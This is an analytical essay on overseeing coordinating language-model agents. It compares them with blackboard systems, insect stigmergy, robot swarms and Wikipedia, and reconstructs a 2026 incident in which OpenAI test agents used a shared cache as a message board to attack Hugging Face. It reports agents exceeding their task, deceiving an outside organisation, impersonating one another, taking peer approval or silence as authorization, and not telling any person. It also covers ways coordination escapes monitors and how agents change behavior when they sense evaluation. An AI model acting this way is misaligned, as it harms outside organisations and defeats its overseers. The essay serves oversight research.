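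These rules worked only when agents followed them and had time to respond. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and took silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. During the attack, an agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

Agents chose the names they posted under, and the board did not verify those names. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Several agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But a signature did not prove that the signer had any authority, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

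The agents also changed how they organized the board. As the main list of entries grew to 14 megabytes, some agents created directories to use as personal inboxes. The first inbox stayed empty. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea and told others how to use its inbox, and the practice spread. One agent inspected another's inbox and copied the pattern for its own.

Technical resets sometimes wiped an agent's recent memory but left its messages on the board. METR found an agent reading messages it did not remember sending. An agent could resume its earlier work from these traces alone, like the solitary wasp continuing its mud funnel.

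### Agents that declined

Some agents that found the board did not join in. One wrote that others were doing something "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another called the activity at Hugging Face malicious and decided to avoid it. METR also found an agent that continued with the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent stopped the plan by objecting that the email would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The objecting agent posted under the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so a single refusal was weak evidence that an agent would stay within its task.

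Agents could also set aside their doubts when other agents approved. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

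None of these agents told a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. A clear reporting channel would give agents a way to report, but it would not help with those that already accepted the board as their authority.

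### Signals that people saw

Any agent that could browse this part of the cache could read the messages, and so could staff with access to Artifactory. Many of the messages used dense abbreviations, but their general purpose was often clear. OpenAI had several opportunities to look more closely.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access | The significance was not clear to the leaders who handled the July outage |
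| June 27 | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a test that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Artifactory failed, and responders found unauthorized changes | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
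| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the attack the next day |

The detection on July 19 came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the attack accelerated. Responders knew of the message board by June 27 at the latest, so observability was not the main problem. The failure that day was letting the test continue. In early July, OpenAI failed to connect the evidence properly. Responders treated the outage as a security problem and repaired the known weaknesses, but they did not recognize that the agents' cooperation was itself a danger.

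OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents stated their intentions openly. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident about which behavior to look for. OpenAI also assumes that the security team would have acted on the alert, which did not happen on June 27.

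A simpler check might also have worked. The part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. METR's initial inspection suggested that, excluding the messages, less than 5 percent of the entries came from ordinary use. A program that compared a sample of new names with the names of real packages would probably have found something wrong without reading the agents' reasoning.

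### The cost of reconstructing what happened

Working out what each agent had done was much harder than finding the board. METR's investigation took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read nearly all of them.

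OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. Its later check indicated that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, so it supplied a broader set. When METR tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors in the broader set, it found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain author for another six. This is good reason to think the set covers most of the activity on the main board.

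The interpretation of the transcripts is less certain. The agents that analyzed them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying by the analysis agents but doubted that they would have noticed it. Counts based on a simple search, such as the number of messages, are therefore more reliable than judgments about why agents acted. Some of the transcripts were also unreliable, and METR and OpenAI disagree about whether the agents' interference affected the records that matter.

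The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, so METR estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Much of this reconstruction would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had logged every read and write with the time and the agent's verified identity.

### What OpenAI changed, and what is still in dispute

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident happened and began building stronger isolation between agents, their host machines and the internet. This closes the main channel but leaves others possible. METR found that agents had also exchanged information in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. METR also says that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards.

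OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 by making uncertainty a reason to pause. The combined hour would have been short enough to interrupt the board long before the attack, but it is long compared with the 40 seconds that some agents wait for a veto.

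Changes to training are meant to teach models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make agents taking ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Those results do not show how agents would behave after hundreds of others had urged them to join in.

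The first dispute was over how much OpenAI would disclose. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defense.

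The August reports answered many of these questions but left gaps. OpenAI has not explained why the sighting in late May did not lead to earlier action, and said in August that it was still reviewing its response. METR did not assess that response or check OpenAI's claims about what its monitors would have caught. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had made some decisions about the report's wording partly because it wanted companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators.

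## Do the classical methods fit language-model agents?

The argument for using the classical methods on language-model agents is that an overseer who can read and control a group's shared workspace can understand and redirect the group. The argument depends on six premises, which blackboard systems, insects and robot swarms met to different degrees.

| Premise | Who relied on it most | What fails or weakens without it |
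|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer knows which media the agents share | Blackboard developers, who built the board themselves | Logs, rules and planted traces, because agents can use a different medium |
| 2. Agents coordinate mainly through those media | Blackboard developers and students of stigmergy | Working out from the log who influenced whom; stopping a group by closing a channel |
| 3. A trace has a stable meaning the overseer can read | Blackboard developers, whose entries had types | Automatic alerts, consistency checks and measures of specialization |
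| 4. Each agent's behavior is simple or fixed enough to model | Students of insects and swarm roboticists | Threshold models, observability tests, calculated timing of commands, diagnosis from a causal model |
| 5. Agents do not adapt to being watched | All three, usually without stating it | Tests on a copy of the workspace; monitors that read agents' reasoning |
| 6. The overseer can act before the group does | Blackboard developers and swarm operators | Alerts, steering, and diagnosis as a way to prevent harm |

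### Unlisted stores and silent agreement

An overseer who runs the agents' machines can list every store and check which agents have permission to read it or write to it. Biologists had no such list and had to discover pheromones by experiment. But the list can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A developer can therefore be mistaken even about where its test environment ends, although these cases did not involve agents coordinating.

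The shared store may also belong to someone other than the developer. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on an investigation by the foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation believes that OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits to its wikis, and that other agents, also likely OpenAI's, took notes about their tasks in a note-taking tool it hosts. It saw no sign that the notes led to coordination. A developer's list of its own systems would not normally include a tool hosted by another organization. The only protection against such stores is to limit what the agents can reach.

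Even a complete list of shared stores would miss coordination that doesn't use one. A blackboard system is designed so that every result goes through the board, but insects also coordinate by direct contact, as when honeybees butt one another. Copies of one language model can match their actions without any contact, because the same training leads them to make the same choices. Suppose two copies must each pick one of 16 file names. If they choose at random, they pick the same name 6 percent of the time. If the model picks "notes" 60 percent of the time and spreads its other choices evenly, they match 37 percent of the time, without sending any message that a log could record.

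However, agents can't use shared habits to pass on a fact that only one of them has. In the experiment at Tampere University, the agents' joint successes fell to zero when each agent's store was private. Closing a channel therefore still stops agents from passing on passwords, results or assignments, though they could all still choose the same shortcut.

### What a revert means

Entries on the vehicle-tracking testbed's blackboard had fixed types, so a program could check them. A task status or test result on a modern board can be just as clear. Language-model agents also usually write in words people can read, which gives their overseer an advantage over a biologist studying pheromones.

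But even a trace with an exact technical definition can mislead. On Wikipedia, a revert cancels an earlier edit. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute studied bots, programs that edit Wikipedia automatically, and treated reverts between them as conflict. They found that one bot first reverted another after a month on average, while people's successive reverts tended to come after two minutes, 24 hours or a year. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* points out that some routine jobs require bots to revert one another's edits. A bot that updates a page a month after another bot's edit can look as if it is retaliating when the log is read this way.

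Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, describe an extreme case in which a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots over 20 days. Addbot was removing links between versions of articles in different languages, which the articles no longer needed because the links had moved to a central database. Someone who had only the log might conclude that Wikipedia had lost control of its bots. Geiger and Halfaker classified such reverts using edit summaries, the short comments that editors attach to their changes, and argue that researchers should interpret traces in context.

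An agent might delete 1,000 entries from a task board because another tool now stores them. An alert based on the number of deletions would go off, and the overseer would need to know the reason to judge whether anything was wrong. Requiring agents to state a reason helps only if the reason is true. Methods that depend on who wrote or read an entry, and when, are less vulnerable. For example, a claim can expire after an hour whatever the agent meant by it.

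### Are language-model swarms really swarms?

Stigmergy appeals to Parunak partly because simple agents are easier to program and to prove correct. An equation with two constants was enough to describe how ants chose a branch on the bridge. Nobody has a comparable equation for a language-model agent. In the Tampere experiment, removing one sentence from the instructions nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra's agents from reading one another's entries.

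An overseer can partly make up for this by repeating tests, because software, unlike an ant, can be restarted from the same state. If an agent posts a password in 5 of 1,000 test runs, the overseer can expect it to do so about once in 200 similar tasks, even without knowing why. The estimate may no longer hold if the model, the prompt or the contents of the workspace change. Tests can also miss rare behavior. Something an agent does once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 test runs.

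Researchers also disagree about whether groups of language-model agents should be called "swarms". Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, tested this with OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for such groups. They ran two classic swarm programs with their original coded rules and again with prompts to a GPT model instead.

The first program, Boids, simulates a flock. At each step, every bird moves away from birds that are too close, moves toward the average position of its neighbors, and adjusts its velocity to match theirs. The new version has three birds and replaces the coded rules with prompts, so each bird needs three prompts per step. Thirty trials of five steps took 3.5 seconds with coded rules and 1,054 seconds with prompts, about 300 times as long. The birds with coded rules were also better at staying together without getting too close.

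In the second program, simulated ants chose between a short path and a long one. By the last part of an 18-step run, the language-model version took the short path every time, compared with 72.8 percent for the original. Given 200 steps, the original took it about 98 percent of the time. The language model's prompt, however, included instructions to explore early and concentrate on the better path later. With an earlier prompt, the model did not explore at all. The result therefore shows that the model could follow a strategy, but not that the strategy arose from the ants' interactions.

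The figure of 300 probably understates the difference in speed. The original ant program took 10.02 seconds for 30 trials of 18 steps and 10.25 seconds for 30 trials of 500 steps, so nearly all the time was fixed overhead. If those timings are accurate, each extra step took about 16 millionths of a second, compared with three seconds for a step of the language-model version.

The experiment is less informative about whether the result was a swarm. Each language-model agent was a prompt that handled one rule, not an individual ant or bird. One calculated how fast the pheromone evaporated, which is a property of the environment. Rahman and colleagues consider the system decentralized because its agents kept no memory between calls and responded only to local inputs. Yet the prompt for choosing a path included the state of both paths and the number of steps in the run, which no real ant would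 know.

Newer systems come closer to the definition. Waggle's agents rely on their own evidence and traces from their neighbors, and the agents on OpenAI's 2026 message board organized themselves. These cases show that language-model agents can coordinate without a central controller, but not that they can do it as efficiently as coded rules. This inefficiency matters less for coding agents, because a single step may take minutes anyway.

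Whether agents have only local information matters more to an overseer than what the system is called. If every coding agent can search the whole repository, a false entry can reach all of them at once, and models in which influence passes from neighbor to neighbor do not apply. Dividing the workspace into areas with different readers would limit how far the entry could spread.

### Agents that notice the observer

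Ants do not change their trails when a biologist films them, and a blackboard module has no information about the developer reading its output. Most swarm research likewise assumed that robots would not change their behavior when observed. Work on Byzantine robots, which send false information, was a partial exception.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, studies how far this assumption fails for language models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how oversight might get worse that drew on 25 interviews with experts. AISI then tested new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*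 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In 96 percent of episodes in one of these tests, a model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The report also says that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them about a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

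An agent that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so these figures don't show how much behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured behavior directly by adding a line to a task's instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but Fable 5.2's drop is large enough that it is hard to assume agents ignore being observed.

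cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a broader measure for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, signs inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much those choices changed, or whether they became better or worse. Nor is the ability limited to one company's models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize evaluations.

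Tests on a copy of the workspace are therefore less reliable than with robots. If an overseer plants a false figure in the copy and the agents check it carefully, they may have been careful because the copy looked like a test. The overseer could make the copy more like the live workspace and compare the results with logs of ordinary work. Peralice's result also suggests that telling agents about monitoring may deter some misbehavior, but only while the agents believe it, whereas an access limit blocks a write regardless of what they believe.

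### Acting in time

In a blackboard system, nothing ran until the scheduler chose it, so the overseer could intervene before any action. Operators of robot swarms could not always intervene before a robot acted, but they had some time to respond because robots take time to cross a field. Language-model agents can do damage in minutes, and developers have sometimes taken months to notice it.

Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth case there, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as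 serious. Searching in two stages makes very large logs manageable, but this search took place after the harm had happened.

To prevent harm, an overseer has to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agents before the harm occurs. Suppose a monitor runs every 10 minutes, a person needs 15 minutes to decide, and stopping the agents takes two. The response can then take up to 27 minutes, while an agent might email a secret to an outsider in one. If the workspace holds outgoing messages for 30 minutes, the overseer has enough time. Holding irreversible actions is therefore more dependable than trying to react faster, although it also slows legitimate work.

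AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes AISI made after agents in its own tests went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. Restricting access reduces the harm agents can do before anyone responds, so the overseer's reaction time matters less.

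### People as a closer comparison

People can reinterpret a sign, plan around a rule or guess that someone is watching, which ants cannot do, but people still coordinate through traces. Parunak's survey suggests that it would be harder to find a working human institution that is not stigmergic than to find examples of human stigmergy. A definition this broad does not explain much by itself, but the survey's examples show how people can influence one another through a shared medium.

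Traffic combines both kinds of trace. Drivers respond to congestion, which is the present state of the road, and to tolls, which are markers. An authority that raises the toll on a crowded road sends some drivers elsewhere without instructing any of them. It doesn't need to hide its purpose, since the toll also affects drivers who understand it. Parunak treats market prices as markers of the same kind. An overseer could give agents a limited budget and charge them more for using an overloaded test server. This should work even if the agents know why, provided they can't bypass the charge or obtain more budget.

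Wikipedia is a closer parallel to a shared repository. Anyone can edit most pages, the software keeps every earlier version, and any editor can restore one. Editors follow pages that interest them, volunteers called patrollers check new articles, and bots revert obvious vandalism. Open-source software projects also keep a history and can reverse changes, but they usually review a change before accepting it. Most Wikipedia edits go live immediately, so Wikipedia is better evidence of how well a community corrects mistakes after they are published.

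### How Wikipedia finds damage

Much of this correction is fast. From 2003 to 2006, Wikipedia's editors and bots repaired an estimated 42 percent of damage within about one page view. But 11 percent lasted for over 100 views, and 15,756 cases, or 0.75 percent, for over 1,000. These figures include only damage that someone eventually repaired, so they understate how long damage lasts.

A page can have many readers and still go unrepaired. In early 2006, someone deleted the whole text of the Wikipedia article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. People edited the page only about once every 19 days, so perhaps none of those readers were editors. Agents that read a false note in a repository may also use it or ignore it without correcting it, so an overseer should not treat a large number of reads as evidence that anyone has checked an entry.

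Bots have made repairs faster, but people still have to fix much of the damage. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, one such bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism when set to wrongly flag at most 0.1 percent of good edits, and about 55 percent when the limit is 0.25 percent. If 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter setting catches about 200 of them and wrongly flags up to about 10 good edits, while the looser one catches about 275 and wrongly flags up to about 24.

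The same detector would be much less useful if harm were rare. Suppose only 100 of a million entries in an agents' workspace are harmful. The stricter setting would catch 40 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only one alert in 26 would be correct. A bot that automatically restores harmless entries would still cause little disruption, but a person who had to read every alert might soon stop taking them seriously.

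Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated ClueBot NG's outages as a natural experiment. During the outages, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors reverted a smaller share of them at first but eventually caught up. Wikipedia thus had other ways to catch bad edits, though they were much slower.

Plausible falsehoods are harder to find than vandalism. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about people or events that never existed. Most did not last long, but a few survived for a long time and other websites cited them. SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*, a public collection from that research, includes 64 that had passed a patroller's check, stayed up for at least a month and had at least 100 views a day. People were poor at telling hoaxes from real articles. An automatic classifier did much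 better, using the article's structure and content, its links with the rest of Wikipedia, and information about the editor who had created it. Similar clues for agents' notes might be whether a claim links to a test result and whether other entries refer to it.

### Where people and agents differ

Wikipedia's editors do not treat language models as ordinary contributors. Bots must be disclosed and need the community's approval, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports a ban on AI-generated articles. The unapproved edits by OpenAI's agents also exposed a gap in monitoring that depends on readers. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. The foundation found them through its own investigation, after other reports of misbehavior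 by OpenAI's agents.

Agents can also produce more than people can read. In the mid-2000s, Wikipedia received about 280,000 edits a day. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 290 people working eight hours a day, which is feasible for a site with many thousands of volunteers. A company has far fewer overseers. The first 1,188 messages on OpenAI's 2026 board appeared within three hours, and one person would have needed about ten hours to check them at 30 seconds each. Automatic monitors can keep up, but then the overseer depends on another model's judgment.

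Restoring an old version is also less effective for agents that act outside the workspace. A Wikipedia editor can remove a false sentence, even if some readers have already believed it, but restoring a file does not recall an email an agent has sent or make a leaked password secret again.

Wikipedia benefits from the variety of its editors, since one person may recognize a mistake that another overlooked. Copies of one model lack this variety. If one copy recognized a test, the others probably would too, and an overseer could mistake their identical good behavior for independent confirmation.

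Finally, Wikipedia editors can gain or lose a reputation. An account's past edits help others decide how closely to check its next one, and administrators can block the account. Enforcement is still a heavy burden on the volunteers who run the site, and Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) connects that strain to the number of bans. An agent that exists for a single task, however, has no past edits to judge and no future privileges to lose. Blocking its login does not stop the next copy from behaving the same way.

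An overseer could keep a record for each combination of model and instructions instead of for each agent. This would help predict behavior, though it would not deter an agent that has no stake in the record. The record would have to start again after every major update. If bad changes occur independently, the overseer needs about 300 changes in a row without a bad one to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the new version's changes are bad.
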